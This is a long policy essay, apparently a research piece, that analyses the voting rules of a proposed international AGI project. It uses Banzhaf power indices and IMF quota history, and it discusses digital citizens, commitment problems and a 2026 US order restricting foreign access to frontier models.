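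Both figures come from a survey of 30,861 people in 24 countries that the Pew Research Center conducted in early 2023. The survey asked whether various systems would be a good way to govern the respondent's country, including military rule and rule by a strong leader who can decide without interference from parliament or the courts (Wike, Fetterolf and colleagues, *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal*, 2024). The share of people who approved of at least one of these two systems ranged from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India (Pew Research Center, *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?*, 2024).

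Pew reports a median of 31% across all 24 countries, less than half of Forethought's 64%. Forethought very probably weighted countries by population. India has about 42% of the 24 countries' people, so it would contribute about 35 of the 64 percentage points, and the other 23 countries would average about 49%. Forethought's 31% for the likely members is presumably also a weighted average that matches Pew's median by coincidence.

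Counting countries equally gives 31%, and counting people equally gives 64%. The 64% figure is relevant to a global project that allocates votes by population. If each state had one vote, India and Sweden would have equal say.

The two groups of countries do differ, however. Weighted by population, about 48% of people across the 24 countries and 26% across the eight likely members approved of rule by a strong leader. The implications are less clear. Wike and colleagues also found that 79% of Indians thought representative democracy a good way to govern, so many respondents approved of both systems. When Pew asked people what would improve democracy in their country, very few proposed replacing it with an undemocratic system.

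Forethought's other argument against autocracy uses a simple model in which a democratic country has a 20% chance at any time of having a leader with authoritarian impulses. If n countries would have to cooperate to make the project autocratic, Forethought puts the chance of that at 0.2 to the power n, or 0.16% for four countries.

The result depends heavily on how votes are allocated. Under MacAskill's draft, the United States could take ordinary decisions alone, so for those decisions n is 1 and the chance stays at 20%. With equal votes among nine members, n would be 5, and the chance that at least five leaders are authoritarian is about 2%. The formula gives 0.03% because that is the chance that five particular leaders are all authoritarian, when any five of the nine would be enough.

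Like the square-root law, this model assumes independence, but countries can become more authoritarian at the same time and for the same reasons. Wike and colleagues found that support for a strong leader had risen since 2017 in eight of 22 countries, including Germany and South Korea. If such trends spread across the coalition, additional members would provide less protection than the model implies.

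The most obvious objection to a coalition is that it excludes most people, since the nine founders have about 9% of the world's population. Forethought values a large electorate because it brings diverse moral views, but its order-of-magnitude comparison considers only the number of people, which is a poor measure of diversity. Adding India or Nigeria would probably bring in more unrepresented views than adding the same number of people from another rich democracy.

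A government's vote also may not reflect what its citizens want. Wike and colleagues report that 83% of Americans told Pew that elected officials do not care what people like them think, as did at least 63% of respondents in every likely member country. In India and Indonesia, where support for authoritarian rule was highest, the figure was 54%. On this measure, the governments in the proposed coalition seem more distant from their citizens than some of those it would leave out.

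Voting in two stages adds to the problem. If the founders share votes by population and each government took office with the support of just over half its citizens, governments with just over half of the board's votes could pass a decision with the backing of little more than a quarter of the coalition's people. Splitting each country's votes between its government and opposition would reduce this effect, but delegations could then disagree publicly about a secret military technology.

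Readers of *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, the forum version of Forethought's note (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026), raised a related objection. One argued that people often agree more with ideologically similar foreigners than with their compatriots, so voters might start to treat national elections as a way to influence global governance. The coalition could then become a single political arena, in which a movement that won elections in several member states at once could control the board, even though each government had gained its seat separately.

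## How much control a share of the votes gives

Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the United States alone would hold 52% of the votes, so a political movement would not need to win elections in several countries to control the project. What the United States could do with that share depends on the threshold for each decision and on whose votes count, and the draft is unclear on the second point.

### Who holds the votes

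The draft's nine founding members are the Five Eyes countries and four states from the semiconductor supply chain. Taiwan makes many of the chips the project would need, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. He leaves out China because he presumes Washington would refuse to include it. Both could join later by buying equity, a share in the project's ownership and profits.

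Votes follow equity, which the draft divides like this:

| Holder | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only |

A country in good standing is a non-member that refrains from unapproved frontier training and from aggression. Half of the reserved 10% goes to these countries in equal shares and half according to population. They probably cannot vote. Although the draft ties votes to equity, it lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. Companies and individuals can buy equity but get no votes.

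In the proposal that Forethought published with the draft, every country with more than 1% of the investment has a seat on the board of governors. The draft does not divide the 15% among the eight smaller founders. Equal shares would give each of them about 1.9% and a seat. If they shared it by population, Australia would have just under 1%, the Netherlands 0.6% and New Zealand 0.2%. None of the three would have a seat, even though the project would depend on Dutch chipmaking machines. Intelsat let small members pool their quotas to share a seat, but MacAskill's proposal has no such rule.

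A seat would be expensive for later buyers. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. One percent of that is $10 billion, nearly a tenth of Kenya's annual output but well under a thousandth of China's. Druschke and Nievas (2026) studied more than 60 international organisations and find that richer countries accumulate more power wherever votes have a fixed price. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), low-income countries pay 26 times as much for voting power, relative to the size of their economies, as high-income countries, which hold 70% of the votes. Rich countries would probably buy the 23% on sale too.

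### What one state could decide alone

Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. The draft lists nine kinds:

- which company or companies develop AGI
- limits on the model specification, such as a ban on loyalty to one country or person
- when to deploy a model
- when to release a model's weights
- whether to transfer intellectual property to private companies
- whether to exclude a country that is willing to pay and follow the rules
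- whether a non-member is in good standing
- amendments to the treaty
- enforcement of the project's agreements

The project's scaling policy, which sets safety conditions for developing more capable models, also needs two thirds. All other decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them even if every other member objected.

Some of these ordinary decisions are very important. Members may train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations outside the project only if the project approves and can verify that the model will not gain the ability to automate AI research. Approval is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could approve a run by an American company and refuse a similar one in Germany. It could also raise or lower the 10²⁷ limit, which the draft lets the project change.

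Starting, pausing and stopping the project's own training runs are not on the list either, although the chance to pause is one of MacAskill's main reasons for wanting a monopoly. The scaling policy might require pauses, but the United States could block any policy it disliked. The draft does not specify whether using a model inside the project counts as deploying it. If internal use does not count, the United States could decide alone to have the project's AI systems do AI research, which is how an intelligence explosion would begin.

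### Measuring voting power

Voting weight is the share of the votes that a member holds, and voting power is how often its vote decides the outcome. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures voting power. It builds on the same idea as Penrose's work of 1946 and takes three steps:

1. List every coalition that has enough votes to pass a proposal.
2. In each one, find the critical members, meaning those whose departure would make the proposal fail.
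3. Count how often each member is critical, and divide by the total for all members.

Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a proposal needs 51. The winning coalitions are A with B, A with C, and all three together. A is critical in all three, meaning that each would lose without it. B is critical only in the first and C only in the second, because A needs just one of them. A therefore has three of the five critical positions, or 60% of the power, and B and C have 20% each, although B has 49 times as many votes as C.

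A member can also have votes but no power. Petróczy (2025) notes in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* that from 1958 to 1972 Luxembourg had a vote in the Council of the European Communities that could never affect the result. Likewise, on ordinary decisions in the draft treaty, the United States would have 100% of the power and every other member would have none.

MacAskill does not calculate voting power for major decisions, so the figures here come from applying Banzhaf's method to his percentages. The first calculation assumes that the four groups of equity holders vote as blocs, that all of them vote, and that countries have bought all of the 23%. A proposal then needs 66.7 votes. No coalition can reach that without the United States, because the others have only 48 votes in total.

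| Coalition | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| US and founders | 67 | US, founders |
| US and buyers | 75 | US, buyers |
| US, founders and countries in good standing | 77 | US, founders |
| US, buyers and countries in good standing | 85 | US, buyers |
| US, founders and buyers | 90 | US |
| All four | 100 | US |

The United States is critical six times, and the founders and the buyers twice each. The United States therefore has 60% of the power, and the founders and the buyers have 20% each, though one bloc has 15 votes and the other has 23. The countries in good standing have 10 votes but no power, because no coalition needs their votes to win.

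This result is fragile because the United States and the other founders together pass the threshold by only a third of a vote. If one percentage point of equity moved from the other founders to the buyers, the other founders' power would fall from 20% to 10%. The buyers would have 30%, the United States 50%, and the countries in good standing 10%.

The blocs are also a generous assumption, since countries often disagree. Suppose instead that each country votes separately, the eight smaller founders have equal shares, ten countries buy 2.3% each, and countries in good standing do not vote. Members then hold 90 votes in total and a major decision needs 60, so the United States needs 8 of the other 38 votes. Its share of the power rises to 93%, leaving 7% for the other 18 countries. Four partners would be enough, and with so many to choose from, it almost never needs any particular one. MacAskill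 advises the other democracies to form a coalition before they approach Washington, and they would need to keep it together on the board as well.

If major decisions needed three quarters of the votes, the United States would have 37% of the power instead of 93%, with no change in any member's votes. Petróczy found a similar effect in the IMF's Board of Governors, where the United States has 16.49% of the votes. Its power is 23.26% when decisions need half the votes and 2.90% when they need 85%. The IMF members' power would match their votes most closely at a threshold of 58% or 59%.

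The 2.90% figure also shows a limit of the index. At the 85% threshold, only the United States can block a decision by itself, yet Japan, China and Germany have the same index. When almost everyone must agree, every large member is critical in nearly all of the few coalitions that succeed. A low index therefore does not always mean little control. In the draft treaty, a threshold of three quarters would make it harder for the United States to pass proposals but would not remove its veto.

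Banzhaf's method also treats every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely, as if each government tossed a coin. Papers such as *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* criticize such assumptions. Britain and Canada would probably vote with the United States more often than chance, which the index does not account for. The index is more useful for comparing voting rules than for predicting votes.

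### Which votes count

All these calculations assume that countries have bought the 23%, but nobody will have bought any of it when the project starts. If only the United States and the other founders vote, the United States has 52 of 67 votes, or 78%. If the countries in good standing also vote, it has 52 of 77, or 67.5%. In both cases it could take major decisions alone.

The United States would still be able to amend the treaty by itself, or lift the ban on an AI that is loyal to one country, as long as members held no more than 78 votes in total, since its 52 votes are exactly two thirds of 78. To end that ability, other countries would have to buy more than 11 points of equity in the first case and more than 1 in the second.

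The United States could also prolong this period. The draft provides for selling the equity in stages but does not list the timing among the major decisions, so the United States could decide when each stage begins. While it held two thirds of the votes, it could exclude would-be members one by one. Sales to companies would not reduce its share of the votes, because companies cannot vote. If countries in good standing had no votes and companies bought 12 of the 23 points, countries could buy at most 11, and the United States would keep its two thirds permanently.

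"Vote share" in the draft could also mean a share of all equity, including the part that nobody has bought. The United States would then start with 52% and need another 14.7 points to pass a major decision. The other eight founders have only 15 points between them, so any of them with more than a third of a point could block the decision until newcomers bought in. With equal shares, all eight would have a veto, whereas under the first reading they would start with no power. The treaty would need to define the total used to calculate vote shares.

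### The clause missing from the treaty text

This problem would largely disappear if the treaty text included the condition from MacAskill's summary that six of the nine founding members must also agree to major decisions.

The founders' consent depends on how many founding states agree, regardless of how much equity the project has sold or who holds it. The United States would always need the support of five of the eight other founders, so any four of them could block it. The four chip suppliers could do this together, as could Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. When only the founders vote, the clause would cut the United States' Banzhaf index from 100% to 25% and raise each smaller founder's from zero to 9%.

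Without the clause, the founders have no dependable check on the United States. At first it would need no other member's votes, and later it could get the 8 votes it needs from the buyers even if all eight founders objected. For example, it might offer a few buyers cheap access to chips. Kill switches and divided model weights could restrain the United States physically, but they would not give its partners a vote.

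The clause puts later members at a disadvantage. With equal shares, the United States and any five founders would have 61.4 of the 90 votes, enough to pass a major decision on their own. Buyers' votes would matter to such a decision only if the countries in good standing also voted, which would raise the threshold. China would then be paying for profits and chips but not for influence, which might make it less likely to join.

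The clause would also need to be in the treaty, where changing it would require the founders' consent. If it were only in the board's rules of procedure, a simple majority might be able to remove it.

### Is a majority the price of American participation?

MacAskill defends giving the United States 52% of the votes on grounds of feasibility. The United States dominates AI, and he thinks the most likely alternative to a joint project is a project that the United States dominates completely. He assumes that no joint project can succeed without the United States, and that it would not accept less influence. A majority also allows quick decisions. On this view, a project with some checks on American power is better than an ideal treaty that the United States refuses to sign.

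*Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* (Lockwood Payton, 2010) describes how states agreed on procedure at the UN conference on the law of the sea in the 1970s. Developing countries had enough votes to impose simple majority rule, but the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Economic Community wanted a more inclusive rule and could refuse to join any agreement reached without them. The majority gave way, and under the "Gentleman's Agreement" of 1974, delegates would not vote on matters of substance until they had exhausted all efforts at consensus.

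But these powerful states were asking not to be outvoted, which is less than asking for the power to outvote everyone else. Under the draft treaty, a state with just over a third of the votes can block major decisions, so the United States could give up 12 of its 52 points and keep its veto. At the IMF it accepts less than 17% of the votes, partly because the 85% threshold lets it veto amendments and changes to members' quotas. A government would probably want more control over AGI than over an international lender, so the United States might not accept a similar share here.

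Much depends on how important American leaders expect AI to be. In MacAskill's first scenario, they expect it to matter about as much as electricity or the internet. Sharing the cost would then be an important reason to cooperate, and the eight smaller founders would pay about $150 billion of a $1 trillion training run. In his second scenario, American leaders expect an intelligence explosion. They would want control more, but their allies would have stronger reasons to make extreme threats, such as withholding chipmaking equipment, banning their citizens from working on American projects, or building a rival system. MacAskill thinks the first scenario is more likely. He also thinks the threats might not need to be very credible, because the draft requires so little of the United States. By the same reasoning, allies who wanted a larger say would need to make more credible threats.

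The defence is convincing for an American veto and fairly convincing for a majority on routine matters, but it does not explain why the United States should be able to take major decisions alone in the project's early years. MacAskill says his rules should meaningfully constrain American power over the most important decisions, so the gap is probably a drafting oversight. His partners could ask him to correct it without reopening the bargain over 52%.

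An informal habit of consensus might soften these rules, but Lockwood Payton cites other scholars who find that consensus produces much the same results as a weighted vote. She also expects the states that would lose a vote to be the ones asking for consensus. Under the draft treaty those are the smaller founders, and the United States would have little reason to agree to consensus.

### Ways to repair the voting rules

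Negotiators could limit the United States' votes, require a fixed number of votes beyond its own, or require separate consent from a group of states. The table compares these options for major decisions, assuming that the smaller founders have equal shares and that countries in good standing do not vote.

| Rule | Support the US needs at first | Support it needs once countries own the 23% | Could the others pass an ordinary decision against it? |
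|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty text | None | 8 of the other 38 votes | No |
| Cap of 40% on US votes | Four of eight founders | 44% of the others' votes | Yes, if seven of eight founders agree at first |
| 12.5 votes beyond the US total | Seven of eight founders | 12.5 of the other 38 votes | No |
| Consent of six of nine founders | Five of eight founders | Five of eight founders | No |

Intelsat's permanent treaty capped the American share of the votes at 40%. A similar cap would be simple and would work however much equity the project sold. When only founders vote, the United States would still have 68% of the power over ordinary decisions, because it would need only two partners to win a vote. But it could lose a vote, and at first it would provide 78% of the founders' money for 40% of the votes. The United States would be more likely to accept a cap that applied only to major decisions.

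Intelsat's interim rule required 12.5 votes beyond the American total. In a joint AI project, this rule would be too strict at first, when two small founders could block any decision, and much looser once other countries had bought in. Negotiators could instead require half of the votes that the largest member does not hold. The United States would then need the support of four of the eight founders at first and 19 of the other 38 votes later. This would give countries that bought in real influence, but if enough of them supported a decision, the United States could still pass it over the opposition of every other founder.

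Separate consent protects the founders best, and it is familiar in organisations with weighted votes. According to Forethought, amendments at the International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, need the support of three fifths of the members holding four fifths of the votes. Petróczy mentions Rapkin and Strand's proposal that the IMF require a majority of both states and weighted votes. A joint AI project could extend separate consent to later members by giving them their own group, like the Seabed Authority's chambers, though each extra group makes deadlock more likely.

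The harm from a deadlock depends on what happens when a vote fails. If members cannot agree to release a model's weights, the weights stay secret and members can vote again later, but if they cannot agree to enforce the treaty, the violation continues. Under every rule in the table, the United States could veto enforcement against itself. Even with a cap of 40%, it would hold more than the third of the votes it needs to block a major decision. The UN Charter deals with a similar problem by requiring a party to a dispute to abstain from some Security Council votes on it. If the draft had the same rule for enforcement, the eight other founders could find the United States in breach with two thirds of their 15 votes.

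## Fixed votes and votes that are revised

Countries grow at different rates, so a vote share that suits a member when a joint project begins may look far too small or too large ten years later. The treaty can fix the original voting weights or revise them as populations, economies or contributions change. Forethought recommends fixed weights because AGI might make population growth extremely fast. MacAskill's draft treaty avoids this problem because votes depend on equity, and a founder's equity doesn't change with its population.

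### How a headcount could hand over control

Forethought argues that after AGI, a state could quickly multiply its population. It could create digital citizens, presumably AI systems or other digital minds granted citizenship, or raise far more children with artificial wombs and robot carers. If a country's votes rose with its population, whichever country grew fastest could seize power over the project.

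Suppose nine founders divide the votes by population. One has 80 million people, and its population doubles every year. The other eight, including the United States with about 340 million people, keep a constant total of 677 million.

| Years of growth | Population (millions) | Share of votes by population | Votes per citizen if weights are frozen (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 10.6% | 1 |
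| 1 | 160 | 19.1% | 1/2 |
| 2 | 320 | 32.1% | 1/4 |
| 3 | 640 | 48.6% | 1/8 |
| 4 | 1,280 | 65.4% | 1/16 |
| 5 | 2,560 | 79.1% | 1/32 |

The growing state overtakes the United States early in the third year. At about the same time, its share of the votes passes one third, which lets it block any amendment that needs two thirds of the votes. The other members therefore have only about two years to abandon the headcount. The state gains a majority early in the fourth year, and from early in the fifth it can amend the treaty by itself.

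If the treaty freezes the weights, the state keeps 10.6% of the votes and cannot take over. But after three years, each of its citizens has one eighth of their starting voting weight, and one eighth of an American's. After 15 years, an American's vote would carry about 33,000 times as much weight as theirs, a gap close in size to the present one between Americans and Tuvaluans in the UN General Assembly. Forethought rejects one vote per state because of such gaps.

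MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that if voting weights start out proportional to population and never change, they could eventually become "very disproportionate". In a footnote, they propose keeping the first arrangements temporary to avoid this.

### Who counts as a citizen

The takeover in the example depends on a loose definition of population. If each state decides who its citizens are and the project accepts the total, a government could register millions of copies of an AI system and claim votes for them. A treaty could instead count only human adults. Children raised by robots would then add no votes for about 18 years, and the draft treaty's interim phase ends at most five years after AGI. Migration could still change vote shares, but far more slowly than doubling each year.

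Counting only human adults would therefore protect a short interim arrangement almost as well as freezing the voting weights, but it would decide in advance that digital minds have no political standing. If digital minds have no interests of their own, that decision is correct, and frozen weights would not harm them either. If they do have interests, both rules give them little or no say, but counting them would reward the government that created the most digital minds. Copies of a single mind would also add very little of the moral diversity that Forethought values in a large electorate.

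A reader of MacAskill and Hadshar's forum post pointed out that the same danger exists inside a democracy, where the faction that multiplies fastest could win national elections. Fixed voting weights between states don't prevent this. The reader would design global governance to withstand as many simultaneous failures as possible. In a joint project, that would mean keeping any one government's share of the votes well below a majority.

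Other bases for voting have a similar weakness. If weights followed national income, the country that automated its economy first could gain votes as quickly as the growing state does in the example, and that country might well be the one with the most data centres. Weights based on the square root of population would only slow a takeover, because a population eight times as large would still give a state 2.8 times the weight.

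### How the IMF revises its votes

The IMF lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, and its members are supposed to revise their voting weights regularly. Each member's quota determines how much it must pay in and most of its votes, and guides how much it can borrow. The Fund measures quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), a unit worth about $1.34 in December 2023.

An IMF member receives one vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota, plus basic votes. Every member has the same number of basic votes, and together these make up 5.502% of the total, according to the amendment reproduced in the Irish Statute Book. With 191 members and total quotas of SDR 476.4 billion, each member gets 1,452 basic votes. Ethiopia's quota of SDR 300.7 million gives it another 3,007 votes, for a total of 4,459. That is 0.09% of the voting power, though Ethiopia has only 0.06% of the quotas (Yaregal,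 2026, *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*). For the United States, with a quota of about SDR 83 billion, the basic votes make almost no difference.

A formula agreed in 2008 indicates what each member's quota share should be:

calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each term is the member's share of the world total, and the Fund rescales the results to add up to 100%. GDP is a blend of output at market exchange rates (60%) and output adjusted for differences in prices (40%). Openness measures current payments and receipts with the rest of the world, and variability measures how much current receipts and capital flows fluctuate. The exponent of 0.95 slightly favours small members, so a country whose weighted average is 1,000 times another's has a calculated share only about 700 times as large.

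The IMF (2025) updates the data every year, and its September 2025 update ran to 2023. But a member's actual quota does not automatically follow the calculation. The Board of Governors, on which every member has a governor, must hold a general review at least every five years, but it proposes a change only "if it deems it appropriate", according to the agreement as published by Justice Canada. Any change in quotas needs 85% of the total voting power, so the United States, with 16.49%, can block one.

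The Fund's founding agreement, as printed in the US Statutes at Large, set a lower threshold: a change in quotas needed four fifths of the votes and the consent of the member concerned. A veto under that rule would take more than 20% of the votes. The United States held 31% of the quotas listed in 1944 but no longer has enough votes for such a veto. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), it let its share fall over time to make room for new members and reduce its costs, while protecting its veto. Raising the threshold made this possible. Lowering it again would require an amendment, which needs three fifths of the members with 85% of the votes, so the United States could block that as well.

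### What recent IMF reviews changed

| Review | Agreed | Effect on members' relative shares | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14th | December 2010 | Moved more than 6% of quota shares | January 2016 |
| 15th | No increase agreed | None | Nothing to bring into force |
| 16th | December 2023 | None | Not when the IMF extended the deadline in May 2026 |

The IMF's fourteenth quota review doubled total quotas. It moved shares towards fast-growing developing economies and other under-represented members, and put Brazil, China, India and Russia among the ten largest members, according to an IMF press release. It took more than five years to come into force, largely because the White House and Congress could not agree on it, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*. If a joint project revised its votes this slowly, a change agreed once AGI existed would take effect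 after the draft treaty's interim phase had ended.

Members then planned to finish the fifteenth review by January 2014, about two years early. They missed both that date and the legal deadline of December 2015. The governors formally "regretted" this, according to the IMF's *Report of the Executive Board to the Board of Governors on Progress*. The review eventually closed without changing any quota.

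In the sixteenth review, the governors approved a 50% increase in quotas, worth SDR 238.6 billion (IMF (2023)). Every member's quota would rise by the same percentage, and basic votes would rise in proportion, so no member's share of the votes would change. Many members had wanted a redistribution, and the decision was not unanimous, according to Central Banking's *IMF members approve 50% increase in quotas*. If the United States had instead received no increase while total quotas rose by half, its quota share would have fallen from 17.4% to 11.6%, and it would have lost its veto.

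Even this neutral increase has stalled. In November 2025 the Executive Board, which runs the Fund from day to day, gave members until 15 May 2026 to consent, and on 8 May it extended the deadline to 15 November (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2025 and 2026). As of April 2026, the United States had not ratified the increase, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2026), a group that monitors the Fund. That month the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, supported a "strong, quota-based" IMF, and the Fund's head was optimistic that Congress would approve the increase (Fitzgerald, *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop*, 2026).

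The promise to redistribute votes has also become weaker. In 2024 the committee of ministers that advises the Fund promised to develop possible approaches to realigning quotas by June 2025. By April 2025 it had postponed this to spring 2026 and was promising only principles, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2025). Members endorsed the Diriyah Guiding Principles in April 2026. The text, published by the IMF (2026), says that quota shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, that the poorest members' shares need protection, and that no member's share should rise or fall excessively in a single review. It records that members disagree about whether the 2008 formula still works and have agreed to develop a new one. The seventeenth review is under way, and the G24 (2026), a group of developing countries, has called for meaningful progress on it.

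China's votes at the IMF and similar institutions have not kept pace with its share of the world economy, which rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. Many observers think this helped persuade China to found the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it has 26.4% of the votes. If a member of an AI project felt similarly under-represented, it might build a rival project, which would break the monopoly that MacAskill wants.

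The IMF is an imperfect guide, because it has 191 members and some need their parliaments to approve changes. Nine founders could revise their votes faster. But the main obstacle would be the same, because if a review can end without a change, members who are over-represented at the start can keep their advantage.

### Five ways to handle change

A joint project could combine several of these rules. In the table, as in the draft treaty, amendments need two thirds of the votes and the United States begins with 52%.

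| Rule | Who can block a change in the weights | Who gains if nothing happens |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights with an expiry date | Members with more than a third of the votes, including the United States alone | Members with more votes than a new agreement would give them, if the old weights continue after expiry |
| Scheduled reviews | The same members, at every review | Members that have grown more slowly than the rest |
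| Automatic updating | Nobody, unless enough members vote to suspend it | Members that grow fastest |
| Cap on one member's share | Nobody can stop the cap from working, but the capped member can block a change to it if the cap is above a third | Every member below the cap |
| Limit on how fast a share may grow | Nobody can stop changes within the limit, but members with more than a third can block a change to the limit | Members whose shares would otherwise fall quickly |

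Automatic updating avoids the IMF's delays. The population count in the Council of the European Union works this way, and so do the IMF's basic votes, which keep a constant ratio to the total. Automatic updating works well when populations or economies change slowly, but it would let the state in the example take control without winning a vote. It would also give power to whoever compiles the statistics. A government that disputed another's population or GDP would need an independent body to settle the figure.

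A cap would limit the growing state's share of the vote to a chosen level, such as the 40% that Intelsat's permanent treaty set for the United States. The state would reach 40% midway through the third year and could then block every major decision, though it could never pass one alone. A cap is weaker against two growing states that cooperate, because each could eventually hold 40%, giving them 80% together. To guard against this, the treaty would have to cap the combined share of any two members or require the consent of a minimum number of states.

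If a limit on growth let a member gain at most one percentage point a year, the state in the example would have 13.6% of the votes after three years instead of 48.6%, and would need about forty years to reach a majority. In the IMF's *Fifteenth General Review of Quotas*, IMF staff examined the opposite safeguard, a "dilution limit" on how much share a member may lose. Both kinds of limit slow the loss of control, which gives members time to renegotiate. Growing members must wait for the votes they are due under the formula, but unlike under a freeze, they eventually receive them.

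Automatically updating shares within such a limit seems the best rule for a permanent arrangement, because a government that prefers the existing weights gains nothing by stalling. Scheduled reviews look weakest because each one needs a new agreement. Members could make a review more attractive by compensating those that lose votes, an option in a report Boston University published on the IMF's seventeenth review. An AI project might compensate them with more computing power or a larger share of profits.

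### Why a freeze needs an end date

The harm a freeze does depends on its length and on how fast populations grow. If one member's population grows by 1% a year and the others' stay the same, five years of frozen weights reduce its citizens' votes per person by about 5%, too little to notice. If its population doubles every year, they fall to one thirty-second. The founders cannot know which of these cases they will face, so an end date limits the harm if they guess wrong. It also makes the freeze easier to accept for a government that expects to grow, because it would give up votes only for a known period.

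An interim arrangement also works better with fixed voting weights. If votes followed population during the interim phase, each government could add citizens to strengthen its position in the negotiations over permanent rules. The state in the example would have a blocking share after little more than two years, well before the draft treaty's deadline, and could then refuse any permanent rule that removed that share.

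Freezing votes removes the reward for population growth only if the permanent rules do not begin with a new headcount. If governments expected one, they would have a strong reason to grow their populations as fast as possible just before the deadline. The interim treaty could prevent this by fixing the date on which any later count must be based, and by specifying that no one added to a population after that date earns votes without the other members' agreement. This would leave the status of digital minds open, but it would prevent any government from settling the question alone by creating them.

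Something must also change on the end date. If the frozen weights continued past it, as the IMF's old quotas have while members delay approving the sixteenth review, they would become permanent unless the members who benefit from them agreed to a change.

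## Making a dominant member keep its promise to renegotiate

An end date protects the weaker members of a joint project only if the strongest member honours it when it arrives, which is doubtful if that member has become much stronger by then.

### Why a growing power cannot easily bind itself

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why states may fail to reach a bargain that would benefit all of them. No authority above states enforces their agreements. A state that expects to become much stronger can promise to share generously later, but the others know it will gain by breaking the promise once it is stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Fearon used it to explain preventive wars, in which a declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later.

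Suppose a leading state and its partners share 100 units of benefit every year for ten years. If the partners refuse to cooperate now, each side loses 10 units once, but the partners secure 40 units a year, for a net total of 390. If they cooperate, the leader will be so strong from the second year on that the partners can get only 5 units a year. Even if the leader gave them all 100 units in the first year, they would receive just 145 over the decade. Both sides would do better if the partners cooperated and received 40 units a year, but from the second year the leader would have no reason to give them more than 5.

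With these numbers, a large first-year payment can replace the promise only if the relationship lasts no more than three years. If it lasts longer, the partners need something that constrains the leader in later years. A duty to renegotiate isn't enough by itself, because the leader could attend every meeting and still offer 5 units.

Fearon also considered bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power, such as strategic territory. Advanced chips are also a source of power. An ally that supplies them to an American-led project strengthens the United States for the next negotiation, so each delivery leaves the ally less able to enforce the promise it received in return.

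This problem was much smaller for Intelsat, because everyone expected American dominance to have declined by the time renegotiation was due. In an AI project, the United States might instead be at its strongest then. If rivals caught up, it would need its partners again and would have similar reasons to renegotiate. A government may also keep its word to protect its reputation, but reputation matters less to a state that expects to need few future agreements.

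### The cut-off of June 2026

A recent order gives some evidence of how reliably the US government lets foreigners use advanced AI. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a leading American developer, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm and covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for every customer late that evening (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Fortune).

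Officials feared that users could bypass the safeguards that block Fable's most dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the bypass it had seen was narrow and that other public models could produce the same results. The order explicitly included citizens of allied countries, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). It applied to British citizens even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

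The department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring it to apply for a licence before giving any foreign person access. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement of this kind unprecedented. One of the department's two legal grounds was a rule about military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026).

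American organisations regained access first. In late June the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included proactive work on security, according to a letter that Reuters saw and the German broadcaster DW described.

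Two unnamed people told CNBC in July that the administration had begun deciding which organisations receive the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

The cut-off lasted less than three weeks and concerned a commercial product. Its legal basis is disputed. The department had long advised that remote access to software was not an export, and a customer with employees in Canada has sued. But MacAskill's project would hire a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to develop its AI, and a similar letter to an American contractor could lock the partners' scientists out of the project overnight, without a board vote. To prevent this, the founders would need an exemption in American law as well as in the treaty. A later Congress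 could still repeal that law, much as Congress undermined the Quebec Agreement in 1946.

### Four safeguards against the strongest member

MacAskill's design has four safeguards that could limit the leader's ability to break its word, whatever its intentions.

Half of the project's computing power would be in founding countries other than the United States. This would discourage the United States from expelling its partners and continuing alone, because it would lose half the machines and its partners could keep using them. If the project's capacity was doubling every year, the loss would set the United States back by about a year. Companies already run data centres in many countries, so this is the easiest safeguard to build.

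However, the draft treaty divides only the project's machines. The United States has 75% of the computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to a UN report cited in Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine*. If Washington took over American companies' data centres, it might quickly replace what it had lost. The safeguard would stop working once the United States had enough machines on its own soil to stay ahead.

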